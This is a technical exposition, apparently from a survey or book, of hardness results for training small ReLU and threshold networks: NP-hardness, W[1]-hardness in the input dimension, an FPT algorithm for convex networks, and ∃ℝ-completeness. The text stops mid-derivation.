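The guarantee of an error at most $n$ times the optimum is very weak for 1000 points, but the method solves realizable data exactly because the optimal error there is zero. In most of their experiments on random data, gradient descent found a lower error when it started from this solution than when it started from zero. Goel and colleagues proved that guaranteeing even a fairly large approximation factor is NP-hard.

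### Two ReLUs on realizable data

Two ReLUs can fit both $e_j$ and $-e_j$ with label 1, because a different unit can be active at each point. Neither point has to be misfit any longer, but the choice of which unit fits which point remains. If neither unit has a bias and both output weights are $+1$, one unit must have $w_j=1$ and the other $w_j=-1$.

Manurangsi and Reichman use this to encode 3-SAT. The signs in one unit represent a truth assignment, and those in the other represent the opposite assignment. Each unit has an extra weight $v$, and one data point makes the two extra weights add up to 4 if both are positive, so at least one is at most 2. Each clause becomes a point with label 0, where a unit's sum is $-v$ plus the number of false literals minus the number of true ones. If all three literals are false, this sum is $3-v$, which is positive when $v\le2$, so the assignment of a unit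 with $v\le2$ must satisfy every clause. The other unit can have $v=3$, which makes its sum at most zero whatever its assignment.

Goel and colleagues' proof also works for any fixed number of units above two. It starts from hypergraph colouring. A hypergraph is a set of vertices together with hyperedges, which are subsets of the vertices of any size. The problem is to colour the vertices with $k$ colours so that no hyperedge has only one colour. With two colours this is set splitting, where the hyperedges are the subsets and the colours are the two parts. Each unit can represent one colour, so using more colours extends the proof to more units.

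Take two colours and hyperedges of at most three vertices, a case that is already NP-hard. As in Blum and Rivest's reduction, each vertex gets its own coordinate, and the data are the unit vectors $e_v$ and the hyperedges' indicator vectors. The labels are the other way round, with 1 for the unit vectors and 0 for the indicator vectors. If $w$ and $w'$ are the weights of the two units, a perfect fit means that

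$$[w_v]_+ + [w'_v]_+ = 1 \ \text{ for each vertex } v, \qquad \Big[\sum_{v\in E}w_v\Big]_+ + \Big[\sum_{v\in E}w'_v\Big]_+ = 0 \ \text{ for each hyperedge } E.$$

If a valid colouring exists, each vertex can be given weight 1 in the unit for its own colour and $-2$ in the other. A hyperedge with both colours has at most two 1s and at least one $-2$ in each unit, so neither sum is positive and the network fits the data.

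Conversely, suppose some weights fit the data. Each vertex has a positive weight in at least one unit, so it can take the colour of one such unit. If all the vertices of a hyperedge had the same colour, their weights in that unit would all be positive, and so would their sum, contradicting the label of 0. The colouring is therefore valid.

This proof is shorter than the one for threshold units, but it assumes that the biases are zero and both output weights are $+1$. If one output weight were $-1$, the two units could cancel at a hyperedge's point. Goel and colleagues consider units without biases, and in that case adding the points $u$ and $-u$ in a new coordinate, both with label 1, forces both output weights to be positive. Each point needs an active unit with a positive output weight, and a unit without a bias cannot be active at both.

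For units with biases, Manurangsi and Reichman use five points at $-2,-1,0,1,2$ in the new coordinate, each labelled with its absolute value. If only one output weight were positive, that unit would have to be active at all four non-zero points, so its output would be linear across all five. Subtracting another ReLU could only bend this line downwards, but the absolute value bends upwards. Both output weights must therefore be positive. The only bend must be at zero, so both units become active there and have no bias.

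Vu had used essentially the same colouring reduction in 1998 for sums with positive output weights. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018) proved the two-unit result independently in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, starting from the same kind of formula as Megiddo's proof for two half-spaces.

The hardness also depends on having few outputs. Suppose a network has at least $k$ outputs, each with its own linear combination of the $k$ hidden units, and both layers' weight matrices have full rank. On realizable data, the labels then span the same $k$-dimensional space as the hidden units' outputs. With $n$ data points, only about $n^k$ patterns of active points can occur in this space, so an algorithm can try them all. For two hidden units, this takes polynomial time in any input dimension. With a single output, the labels give only one combination of the two units,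 and the problem is NP-hard.

### A ReLU at the output

Boob and colleagues studied Blum and Rivest's network with ReLUs in place of all three threshold units, so the output unit applies a ReLU to the combined hidden outputs instead of just adding them. They proved that fitting this network exactly to labels of 0 and 1 is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of separating points with two half-spaces.

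Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are linear functions that are both positive at the points with label 1, while at least one is negative at each point with label 0. For a small enough $\rho>0$, the network

$$\tfrac1\rho\big[\rho-[-h_1(x)]_+-[-h_2(x)]_+\big]_+$$

fits the data. At a point with label 1, both inner brackets are zero and the output is $\rho/\rho=1$. At a point with label 0, their sum is at least $\rho$, so the output is 0.

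The converse is harder, because the network can also fit some data in other ways. To output 1 at every point with label 1, the output unit must receive the same sum at all of them. This could happen while one or both hidden units are active, for instance if their contributions cancel. Boob and colleagues rule this out by adding twelve points in two new coordinates. The four with label 1 are $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The eight with label 0 lie just below and to the left of these four and of the origin, which also has label 1. They then show case by case that both hidden units must be inactive at every point with label 1, which gives the two half-spaces.

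### Why the largest error is an exception

One ReLU is easy to train on noisy data if the aim is to minimise the largest error at any point instead of the total. Froese and colleagues gave an algorithm that is polynomial in both $n$ and $d$. To test whether a largest error of $\gamma$ is possible, it uses the constraints

$$\begin{cases} y_i-\gamma\le w\cdot x_i+b\le y_i+\gamma & \text{if } y_i>\gamma\\ w\cdot x_i+b\le y_i+\gamma & \text{if } y_i\le\gamma,\end{cases}$$

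and requires $\gamma\ge-y_i$ for every negative label, since the output cannot be below zero. An output of 0 is acceptable at a point with a non-negative label exactly when that label is at most $\gamma$. The label alone therefore determines whether the weights may give up on the point. Giving up on one point doesn't use up any of the error allowed at the others, as it would if the errors were added together.

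In the set-cover data, for example, the largest error is $\eta$ whether the weights fail to fit one subset's point or all of the subsets' points, so minimising the largest error no longer requires finding a small cover.

To find the smallest possible maximum error $\gamma$, the algorithm first sorts the positive labels. While $\gamma$ stays between two consecutive labels, the same points need a lower bound, so a linear program can treat $\gamma$ as another unknown. Binary search finds the right interval after solving about $\log_2 n$ linear programs, or about ten for 1000 points. For the points $0,1,2$ with labels $0,1,0$, the smallest possible $\gamma$ is $\tfrac12$, achieved by a constant output of $\tfrac12$.

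The exception doesn't extend to two ReLUs. Deciding whether two ReLUs can achieve a total error of zero is NP-hard, and the total error is zero exactly when the largest error is zero.

### The dimension of the hard data

Most of these reductions need a high input dimension. The colouring reduction uses one coordinate per vertex, so a hypergraph with 1000 vertices becomes a data set in about 1000 dimensions. The others use one per subset, integer or variable. But Boob and colleagues' reduction adds only two dimensions to the points it starts from. Froese and colleagues observed that training the network with a ReLU output is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to dimension, because separating points with two half-spaces is. Froese and Hertrich later obtained a similar result for the sum of four ReLUs.

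The proofs from 2018 to 2020 do not show whether training is hard in low dimension, either for one ReLU on noisy data or for the sum of two on realizable data. The set-cover and colouring data could not show this because their coordinates, like those in Blum and Rivest's proof, take only a few different values. Froese and colleagues note that with $\sigma$ possible values, the enumeration algorithm trains one ReLU in time $\sigma^{d^2}$ times a polynomial in $n$ and $d$. In 2021 they settled the question for one ReLU with a reduction from clique that encodes vertices as positions on a circle.

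## Why the dimension stays in the exponent: the clique reduction of 2021

The hardness proofs of 2018 left room for training on noisy data much faster than by enumeration, for example in $2^d \cdot n^2$ steps. In 2021 Froese and colleagues ruled this out, under standard assumptions, for a single ReLU and every loss $|\hat y-y|^p$ with $0\le p<\infty$. Their theorem has three parts:

- training is NP-hard
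- training is W[1]-hard with respect to $d$
- if ETH holds, no algorithm trains the unit in time $\rho(d)\cdot n^{o(d)}$, for any computable function $\rho$.

One reduction proves all three. Froese and colleagues found it particularly surprising that a single unit is enough for hardness, because a ReLU differs from a linear model only in its bend at one hyperplane, and linear models are easy to train.

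### Vertices as points on a circle

The proof reduces from multicoloured clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph with $N$ vertices in $q$ colours has a clique containing one vertex of each colour. The reduction gives each colour two input coordinates, so $d=2q$ regardless of $N$.

The two coordinates of a colour form a plane, and each vertex of that colour gets its own point on the unit circle in this plane. The points need rational coordinates, so that a computer can write them down exactly. The formula

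$$\left(\frac{1-i^2}{1+i^2},\ \frac{2i}{1+i^2}\right)$$

provides as many as necessary. For $i=1,2,3$ it gives $(0,1)$, $(-\tfrac35,\tfrac45)$ and $(-\tfrac45,\tfrac35)$. Let $x_v$ be the point in $2q$ dimensions that has vertex $v$'s two numbers in the coordinates of its colour and 0 everywhere else. The data set is then:

1. For each vertex $v$, the point $x_v$ with label 1.
2. For each pair of vertices $u$ and $v$ that cannot both belong to the clique, because they have the same colour or are not neighbours, $M$ copies of the midpoint $(x_u+x_v)/2$ with label 0.

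The target for the total error is $\gamma=N-q$. A ReLU reaches it by outputting 1 at the points of $q$ vertices, which form the clique, and 0 at every other data point. $M$ is large enough that even a small error at one midpoint, repeated $M$ times, exceeds the target.

The points lie on a circle so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. This means the unit can select any single vertex of a colour. If three points lay on a straight line, no linear function could be larger at the middle one than at both of the others.

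### An example with four vertices

Suppose a graph has two red vertices, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and two blue ones, $B_1$ and $B_2$. In each colour's plane, the first vertex is at $(0,1)$ and the second is at $(-\tfrac35,\tfrac45)$. The data are four-dimensional, and the target error is $4-2=2$.

To choose $R_1$ and $B_2$, set the weights to 10 times the positions of these two vertices and the bias to $-9$:

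$$w=10\cdot\left(0,\,1,\,-\tfrac35,\,\tfrac45\right)=(0,10,-6,8),\qquad b=-9 .$$

The ReLU then has these outputs at the vertices' points and at all six midpoints:

| Point | $w\cdot x+b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | $10-9=1$ | 1 |
| $R_2$ | $8-9=-1$ | 0 |
| $B_1$ | $8-9=-1$ | 0 |
| $B_2$ | $10-9=1$ | 1 |
| midpoint of $R_1$ and $B_2$ | $1$ | 1 |
| midpoint of $R_1$ and $R_2$ | $0$ | 0 |
| midpoint of $R_1$ and $B_1$ | $0$ | 0 |
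| midpoint of $R_2$ and $B_2$ | $0$ | 0 |
| midpoint of $B_1$ and $B_2$ | $0$ | 0 |
| midpoint of $R_2$ and $B_1$ | $-1$ | 0 |

The network outputs 1 at only one midpoint, that of the two chosen vertices, $R_1$ and $B_2$. If these vertices are neighbours, their midpoint is not in the data set. The only errors are at $R_2$ and $B_1$, where the output is 0 instead of 1, so the total error is 2. If $R_1$ and $B_2$ are not neighbours, the data set contains $M$ copies of their midpoint with label 0. For squared error, $M$ is 289 here, so the total error rises to 291.

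Suppose no red vertex has a blue neighbour. The data set then contains all six midpoints, for a total of $4+6\cdot289=1738$ points, and no weights bring the error down to 2. Choosing only $R_1$, with weights $(0,10,0,0)$ and bias $-9$, gives an error of 3.

### From a clique to weights and back

The example's weights follow a general rule. A point on the unit circle has inner product 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other point on the circle. Let $1-\varepsilon$ be the largest inner product between two different points that the reduction uses, so $\varepsilon=\tfrac15$ in the example.

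Suppose the graph has a multicolored clique, and let $c_j$ be the position on the circle of its vertex of colour $j$. Set

$$w=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,(c_1,c_2,\dots,c_q),\qquad b=1-\frac{2}{\varepsilon}.$$

At the point of a clique vertex, the weighted sum including the bias is $\frac2\varepsilon+1-\frac2\varepsilon=1$. At the point of any other vertex it is at most

$$\frac2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+1-\frac2\varepsilon=-1 ,$$

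so the output there is 0. At a midpoint, the sum is the average of the sums at the two vertices. Every midpoint in the data comes from a pair with at most one vertex in the clique, so the average is at most $(1-1)/2=0$ and the output is 0, as the label requires. The only errors are at the $N-q$ vertices outside the clique, and each is 1.

For the other direction, suppose some weights have a total squared error of at most $N-q$. The outputs may be any non-negative numbers, so the proof needs a cutoff above which a vertex counts as chosen. It uses

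$$\delta=\frac{1}{4(N-q+1)},\qquad M=16\,(N-q)(N-q+1)^2+1 ,$$

and a vertex is chosen if the output at its point is greater than $\delta$.

At least $q$ vertices are chosen. Otherwise there would be at least $N-q+1$ points with label 1 and an output of at most $\delta$, and their total error would be at least

$$(N-q+1)(1-\delta)^2\ \ge\ (N-q+1)(1-2\delta)\ =\ N-q+\tfrac12 ,$$

which exceeds the target.

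Any two chosen vertices are also neighbours with different colours. Otherwise the data would contain $M$ copies of their midpoint. The weighted sum at the midpoint is the average of the sums at the two vertices, which both exceed $\delta$, so the output at the midpoint also exceeds $\delta$. The $M$ copies would then add more than $M\delta^2$ to the error, which is greater than $N-q$. Since there are only $q$ colours, exactly $q$ vertices are chosen, and they form a multicolored clique.

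An output weight of $-1$ would not help, because the output would never be positive and the error would be at least 1 at each of the $N$ vertices' points.

The coordinates take many different values, as any proof of hardness in low dimension requires. With 100 vertices of one colour, the closest two points on the circle almost coincide, with an $\varepsilon$ of about $2\times10^{-8}$, and the weights in the recipe are as large as 98 million. But these numbers can be written with few digits, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time.

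### What each assumption rules out

For squared error, the data set has at most about $8N^5$ points, most of them copies. Suppose an algorithm could train one ReLU in $f(d)\cdot n^c$ steps for some fixed $c$. On this data set, it would find a multicolored clique in about $f(2q)\cdot(8N^5)^c$ steps, which is a function of $q$ times a fixed power of $N$. Clique would then be fixed-parameter tractable, and FPT would equal W[1]. This argument works whenever the dimension depends only on $q$, so a reduction with $d=q^2$ would also have proved W[1]-hardness.

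Ruling out $n^{o(d)}$ running time also requires the dimension to grow at most linearly in $q$. This bound follows from the one for clique, which excludes running times of the form $f(q)\cdot N^{o(q)}$. An algorithm that trains one ReLU in $n^{\sqrt d}$ steps would find a clique in roughly $N^{5\sqrt{2q}}$ steps, which would violate the clique bound. If the reduction had $d=q^2$ instead, the same algorithm would take about $N^{5q}$ steps. That is slower than trying every set of $q$ vertices, so there would be no contradiction. Giannopoulos and colleagues had noted in 2009 that their reductions, too, give stronger lower bounds the more slowly the dimension grows with the clique size.

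In 2021 the clique bound followed from ETH. Now that ETH has been refuted, the bound needs another premise. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) discusses one such premise, a hypothesis about cliques in square grids of vertices. The bound could still be true without a new proof, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as the blog Computational Complexity notes. The W[1]-hardness of training does not depend on ETH.

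If the clique bound holds, the exponent of $n$ in the fastest algorithm for training one ReLU is proportional to $d$. Enumeration already has such an exponent, so Brand and colleagues describe its dependence on the dimension as asymptotically optimal, even for one unit. The reduction does not determine the constant of proportionality. For example, it does not rule out a training algorithm that takes $n^{d/10}$ steps. With $n$ around $8N^5$ and $d=2q$, that algorithm would find cliques in about $8^{q/5}N^q$ steps, which is no faster than trying every set of $q$ vertices.

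The same lower bounds apply to proper learning when the data may come from any distribution.

### Losses, labels and sparse data

The proof works for other losses after a change to $\delta$ and $M$. When the loss counts the points the unit does not fit exactly ($p=0$), $M=N-q+1$ copies are enough, because every wrong output adds 1 to the loss, however small the error. For $p\ge1$, $\delta$ is $1/(2p(N-q+1))$ and $M$ grows like $N^{p+1}$, which is polynomial for every fixed $p$.

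The reduction fails at $p=\infty$, where the loss is the largest single error. A unit that outputs $\tfrac12$ everywhere has a largest error of $\tfrac12$ on this data, whether or not the graph has a clique. Linear programming can train one ReLU for that loss in polynomial time, so no reduction could succeed unless P = NP.

Froese and colleagues note that the idea also works for losses other than powers of the error, as long as a polynomial number of copies can make the total loss from a small error at a midpoint too large. A loss that is extremely flat around zero would not meet this condition. For example, if an error of $\delta$ added only $e^{-1/\delta}$ to the loss, the reduction would need exponentially many copies.

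All the labels in the construction are 0 or 1, and no data point has more than four non-zero coordinates. A vertex's point uses only its own colour's plane, and a midpoint uses at most two planes. Two planes are enough because we can check whether $q$ vertices form a clique by checking each pair, and each check becomes a data point in two planes. So restricting the data to binary labels and points with only a few non-zero coordinates does not make the problem tractable. Froese and colleagues left open whether training is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ when every point has at most three non-zero coordinates.

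A problem that is W[1]-hard in $d$ may become fixed-parameter tractable if the running time may also depend arbitrarily on a second quantity. The target error is an unpromising candidate, because dividing every label by 1000 divides the best squared error by a million and leaves the problem as hard as before. The number of data points would work, since $n$ points have at most $2^n$ dichotomies, but a running time of $2^n$ is practical only for tiny data sets. Froese and colleagues suggested looking for a measure of how far the data are from an easy special case.

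Froese and Hertrich observed that the same construction works for one threshold unit. The proof is simpler in this case because the output is always 0 or 1, so it needs no cutoff. In the earlier proof for this unit by Giannopoulos and colleagues, a vertex is a possible value of one weight. Here a vertex is a data point, and the direction of two weights determines which vertex of a colour is selected.

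### Four ReLUs on realizable data

A hardness proof for a single ReLU needs noisy data. Froese and colleagues left open whether low dimension makes it easier to fit realizable data with two or more ReLUs. Froese and Hertrich later showed that deciding whether four ReLUs can fit a data set perfectly is W[1]-hard with respect to $d$, and the clique bound again rules out running times of $\rho(d)\cdot n^{o(d)}$.

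The proof starts from the W[1]-hard problem of separating two sets of points, $Q$ and $P$, with two hyperplanes, so that every line segment from a point of $Q$ to a point of $P$ crosses at least one of them. If a hard instance has a solution, it has one in which $Q$ lies in a single quadrant, $P$ lies in the two quadrants next to it, and every point is more than $\varepsilon=1/m^3$ away from both hyperplanes, where $m$ is the number of points.

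The reduction gives label 1 to the points of $Q$ and label 0 to those of $P$. For each $q$ in $Q$ and $p$ in $P$, it adds two points on the segment between them. One has label 1 and lies at distance $\varepsilon/2$ from $q$, and the other has label 0 and lies at distance $\varepsilon/2$ from $p$. The dimension does not change, and the number of points grows to at most about $m^2$.

Suppose two hyperplanes separate the sets in this way. Let $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ be the signed distances of $x$ from them, with the signs chosen so that $g_1$ is positive and $g_2$ negative on $Q$. At each point of $P$ the two distances then have the same sign. Two ReLUs can form a steep ramp,

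$$S(t)=[\beta t]_+-[\beta t-1]_+,\qquad \beta=4/\varepsilon ,$$

which rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of only $\varepsilon/4$. The network $S(g_1(x))-S(g_2(x))$ has four ReLUs and fits all the data. On $Q$ its output is $1-0=1$, and on $P$ it is either $0-0$ or $1-1$. The added points are so close to the ends of their segments that the ramps do not separate them from those ends.

A one-dimensional example has $Q=\{0\}$ and $P=\{-1,1\}$, which the hyperplanes $x=-\tfrac12$ and $x=\tfrac12$ separate. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the added points are $\pm0.1$ with label 1 and $\pm0.9$ with label 0, and the network is

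$$[20x+10]_+-[20x+9]_+-[20x-10]_+ +[20x-11]_+ .$$

Its output is $10-9=1$ at $x=0$ and $12-11=1$ at $x=0.1$. At $x=0.9$ it is $28-27-8+7=0$.

For the converse, suppose four ReLUs fit the data. Along a segment from $Q$ to $P$, the labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, so the network's output must bend downwards somewhere before the third point and upwards somewhere after the second. Only a unit with output weight $-1$ can bend it downwards, and only one with output weight $+1$ can bend it upwards. So every such segment crosses the hyperplane of at least one unit of each sign. One sign belongs to at most two of the four units, and the hyperplanes of those units separate $Q$ from $P$.

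The argument needs the added points because, without them, the output could fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 along the whole segment. Threshold units cannot do this, because their output changes only in jumps. The original points are therefore enough for them, and one threshold unit replaces each ramp. It follows that fitting realizable data with two threshold units and a weighted sum at the output is also W[1]-hard.

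The method does not work for three ReLUs because one of the signs would occur at most once. The network could then fit the data only if a single hyperplane separated $Q$ from $P$, which linear programming can check quickly. Froese and Hertrich left open whether a network with two or three ReLUs can be trained to fit realizable data in FPT time with respect to $d$.

Froese and Hertrich explain that the theorem holds for every fixed $k\ge4$, because extra data points, placed far from the others, can use up the ReLUs beyond the first four. They expect the theorem to extend easily to maxout and other piecewise linear units, but think sigmoids, which have no sharp bends, would probably need quite different methods.

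The theorem also rules out some approximate training because its target error is zero. An algorithm that always gets within some factor of the minimum error, however large the factor, must find a perfect fit whenever one exists. So no such algorithm runs in FPT time with respect to $d$ unless FPT = W[1]. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that may exceed the minimum error by a small fixed amount, because such an algorithm does not have to find perfect fits.

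### Networks that compute convex functions

The proof for four ReLUs uses output weights of both signs. If all of them are $+1$, the network computes a sum of convex functions, which is itself convex. For this case Froese and Hertrich found an algorithm that decides whether $k$ ReLUs can fit the data perfectly, and finds the weights if they can, in time

$$2^{O(k^2d)}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(k,L),$$

where $L$ is the number of bits in the data. The dimension no longer appears in the exponent of $n$, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ and $k$ together.

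The network has at most $2^k$ linear pieces, one for each set of units that may be active together. Given the correct piece for each data point, a linear program can find the weights. Guessing the piece separately for each of the $n$ points would take up to $2^{kn}$ attempts, but convexity reduces this number.

Let $I$ be a set of units. At any point $x$,

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}[w_j\cdot x+b_j]_+\ \ge\ \sum_{j\in I}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

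because leaving out a ReLU, or replacing it with its weighted sum, can never increase the total. So the network's output is never below any of its pieces, even where other pieces apply. After each guess, the algorithm takes every data point $x$ that has no piece yet and every set $I$. It uses a linear program to find the smallest value $\mu$ that the right-hand side can have at $x$, given the guesses so far, and compares it with the label $y$:

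- If $\mu>y$, the network's output at $x$ is bound to be too high, so the algorithm abandons this series of guesses.
- If $\mu=y$, a perfect fit is possible only if $x$ lies on the piece of $I$. The algorithm assigns it there without guessing.
- If $\mu<y$ for every $I$, the piece of $x$ remains undecided.

Suppose the data are one-dimensional and the algorithm has placed the points 0 and 2, with labels 0 and 2, on the same piece. That piece must have the value 1 at $x=1$. If the data set contains the point 1 with label 1, that point must also lie on the piece. If its label is $\tfrac12$ instead, the guesses were wrong.

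When no point has a forced piece, the algorithm picks an undecided point and tries all $2^k$ pieces for it. Since $\mu<y$, each choice adds an equation that some of the remaining weights violate, which lowers the dimension of the set of possible weights by at least one. There are $k(d+1)$ weights and biases, so after at most $k(d+1)+1$ guesses the algorithm has either placed all the points or run out of possible weights. For two ReLUs, this gives at most $4^7=16{,}384$ sequences of guesses in the plane and about $7\times10^{13}$ in ten dimensions. These numbers don't depend on the number of data points, though a larger data set requires more linear programs for each guess.

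With output weights of both signs, the units with weight $-1$ can make the output lower than a piece, so the algorithm cannot identify forced points and may have to guess for every one. A similar method cannot work for four ReLUs with output weights of both signs unless FPT = W[1]. If all the output weights are $-1$, the network computes a concave function, and flipping the signs of the labels gives the convex case.

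The algorithm also only works when the network can fit the data exactly. A single ReLU with output weight $+1$ is a convex function, and the clique reduction shows that training it on noisy data is W[1]-hard. Even on realizable data, the algorithm's running time is exponential in $d$. The colouring reduction for two ReLUs uses output weight $+1$ for both, so fitting convex networks is NP-hard when the dimension can grow.

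## Hardness with two-dimensional data, 2021 to 2026

On $n$ two-dimensional data points, enumeration trains a network with $k$ hidden units by trying about $n^{2k}$ combinations of dichotomies. For 1000 points, that is $10^{12}$ combinations with two units and $10^{120}$ with 20. Low dimension therefore helps only when the network is small.

Arora and colleagues asked whether another algorithm could do better for fixed $d$, with a running time "polynomial in the data size and/or the number of hidden nodes". Froese and Hertrich point out that the "and/or" combines two questions. The "and" version requires a running time polynomial in $n$ and $k$ together, like $(nk)^d$. Froese and Hertrich proved that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, because deciding whether $k$ ReLUs can fit a data set exactly is NP-hard even when $d=2$.

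With "or", the exponent of $n$ only has to be independent of $k$, as in $2^k n^d$. For 20 units and 1000 points in the plane, that would be only about $10^{12}$ steps. In January 2024 it was still open whether such an algorithm exists, for both threshold units and ReLUs. One is known for the special case of a perfect fit by ReLUs whose output weights all have the same sign.

### A formula as a pattern of stripes

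The reduction starts from an NP-complete variant of 3-SAT. Each clause lists three unnegated variables, and the question is whether some assignment makes exactly one variable true in each clause. Froese and Hertrich encode the assignment in the directions of stripes in the plane.

Each stripe is a function that they call a levee, after the raised bank along a river. Across the stripe, the output rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 for a while and falls back to 0. Outside the stripe it is 0. Four ReLUs produce a levee through the origin:

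$$[t+2]_+-[t+1]_+-[t-1]_++[t-2]_+,\qquad t=x_2-s\,x_1 ,$$

where $s$ is the slope of the stripe. A group of data points called a selection gadget forces $s$ to take one of a few allowed values:

1. Thirteen points on the vertical axis fix the levee's cross-section there, with bends at heights $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$.
2. Nine points on each of two vertical lines, very close to the axis on either side, have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Fitting them takes four bends on each line. If only four ReLUs are available, the same four ReLUs must make the bends on all three lines, which forces each side of the levee to have parallel edges.
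3. For every two neighbouring allowed slopes, two more points with label 0 exclude the slopes in between.

If the allowed slopes are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, one of the points in the last group is $(4,2)$. At $x_1=4$, the levee with slope 0 covers heights from $-2$ to 2 and the levee with slope 1 covers heights from 2 to 6, so both are zero at this point. A levee with slope $\tfrac12$ would be centred at this point and output 1, which contradicts the label.

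For a formula with $m$ clauses and $v$ variables, Froese and Hertrich stack $m+v$ gadgets along the vertical axis and allow $k=4(m+v)$ ReLUs, four per gadget. A variable's levee can have slope $-1$ for true or $1$ for false. A clause's levee can have one of three slopes between $-1$ and $0$, one for each variable in the clause, and the slope it takes indicates which variable is true.

Further data points make these choices agree. For each variable in each clause, a point with label 1 lies where the clause's levee for that variable would cross the variable's levee for "false". Neighbouring gadgets are at least $16m+6$ apart, so no other possible levee reaches this point. The output there would be 2 if both levees were present and 0 if neither were, so exactly one must be present. The clause's levee therefore marks a variable if and only if that variable is true.

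Take a single clause with the variables $A$, $B$ and $C$. The clause's gadget is at height 22, and those of the variables are at $-22$, $-44$ and $-66$. The clause's levee can have slope $-1$ for $A$, $-\tfrac12$ for $B$ or $0$ for $C$. If $A$ is true and the other two are false, the outputs at the three connecting points are:

| Data point | Variable | Clause's levee, slope $-1$ | Variable's "false" levee | Output |
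|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(22,0)$ | $A$ | 1 | absent | 1 |
| $(44,0)$ | $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(88,22)$ | $C$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If $B$ were also true, its "false" levee would be absent and the output at $(44,0)$ would be 0. If all three variables were false, the output would be 2 at the point of whichever variable the clause's levee marked. With more clauses, a variable still has only one levee, so it has the same value in every clause that contains it.

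This small example has 16 ReLUs and 137 data points. In general, the construction has eight to ten data points per ReLU, so the number of ReLUs in the hard instances grows in proportion to the number of data points. This is consistent with enumeration taking polynomial time when $k$ is fixed.

Adding coordinates that are always zero extends the theorem to every fixed $d\ge2$, but the theorem does not cover $d=1$. Since the target error is zero, the theorem also implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any factor of the minimum unless P = NP. The proof does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

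Two threshold units are enough for each stripe, because the output can jump from 0 to 1 and back. The same argument with $k=2(m+v)$ proves NP-hardness, which answers a question by Khalife and Basu. Megiddo's planar theorem allows any function of the hidden units' outputs, whereas here the output is a weighted sum.

### The existential theory of the reals

With one output, deciding whether a perfect fit exists is in NP. A proposed solution can list the signs of the output weights and the points that activate each unit. Linear programming can then check whether suitable weights exist, and if they do, at least one suitable set consists entirely of fractions with few digits. With two outputs, the problem is probably not in NP, even for two-dimensional data.

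The class ∃ℝ describes the difficulty of this training problem. It contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to the existential theory of the reals, which is the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, possibly joined by "and", "or" and "not". A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time.

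NP is contained in ∃ℝ because polynomials can express satisfiability. The equation $x(1-x)=0$ restricts $x$ to 0 or 1, and the clause "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$" becomes $x+(1-y)+z\ge1$. Every problem in ∃ℝ can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time.

Most theorists expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. They expect this mainly because a solution consists of real numbers, which may be impossible to write down briefly. For example, the fifty short equations $x_1=2$, $x_2=x_1^2$, $x_3=x_2^2$ and so on force the last number to have more than $5\times10^{14}$ binary digits. Other equations have only irrational solutions. A proof that the problem is in NP would need some other kind of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and none is known.

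*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) uses the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square to illustrate how hard such problems are in practice. A fairly short formula can express whether a square of a given side is large enough, but when the paper was written, researchers knew only that the smallest side was between about 3.79 and 3.88.

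### Special architectures

Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs. All input values and labels are 0 or 1, and the target error is zero. The input dimension grows with the size of the instance, so this first result does not cover low-dimensional data.

The units in their networks compute the identity function, so they pass on the weighted sums they receive. The only non-linear relation comes from multiplying a weight in the first layer by one in the second. If an input of 1 reaches an output through two connections in sequence, with weights $y$ and $z$, and the label is 1, a perfect fit requires $yz=1$. Another data point can force a third weight $x$ to equal $z$, so that $xy=1$. To encode a sum, a data point with the label 0 activates three inputs that lead to the same output, which forces the three weights to satisfy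 $w_1+w_2+w_3=0$.

Solving systems of equations of the forms $X+Y=Z$ and $XY=1$ is ∃ℝ-complete, so these gadgets are enough to prove hardness. But the proof depends on leaving out many connections between layers. If the same networks were fully connected, training them would be an easy matrix factorisation problem. Abrahamsen and colleagues sketched, without a complete proof, how to replace the identity units with ReLUs, and conjectured that training fully connected networks is just as hard.

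### Two inputs and two outputs

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues proved the conjecture for ReLUs in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022). Their networks are fully connected, with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. The data have only 13 different labels, each a pair of numbers, and the target error is again zero. The number of hidden units is part of the problem input, and there are at most ten times as many data points as hidden units.

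Their construction also uses levees, but with fixed directions. The steepness $s$ of one side of a variable's levee encodes the variable's value, $X=s-1$. The data points allow any $s$ from $\tfrac32$ to 3, so $X$ can be any real number from $\tfrac12$ to 2.

Additions take place where three levees cross. Each side has height 3 along a known line. One unit of distance uphill from this line, the height is $3+s=4+X$, and one unit downhill it is $3-s=2-X$. A data point that lies uphill on the levees of $X$ and $Y$ and downhill on that of $Z$ has the output

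$$(4+X)+(4+Y)+(2-Z)=10+X+Y-Z .$$

Giving this point the label 10 in both outputs forces $X+Y=Z$.

The equation $XY=1$ needs the second output. Both outputs use the same hidden units, so their bends can occur only along the same lines, although each output has its own weights and can ignore some of the units. Bertschinger and colleagues design a levee with five units in which the first output stops rising exactly where the second starts. The first output has steepness $s_X$, passes height 3 at a fixed line and stops rising at height 6. The second starts from 0 with steepness $s_Y$ and reaches height 3 at another fixed line, which is 3 units of distance from the first. The distance from the first line to the shared bend is $3/s_X$, and the distance from there to the second line is $3/s_Y$. Therefore

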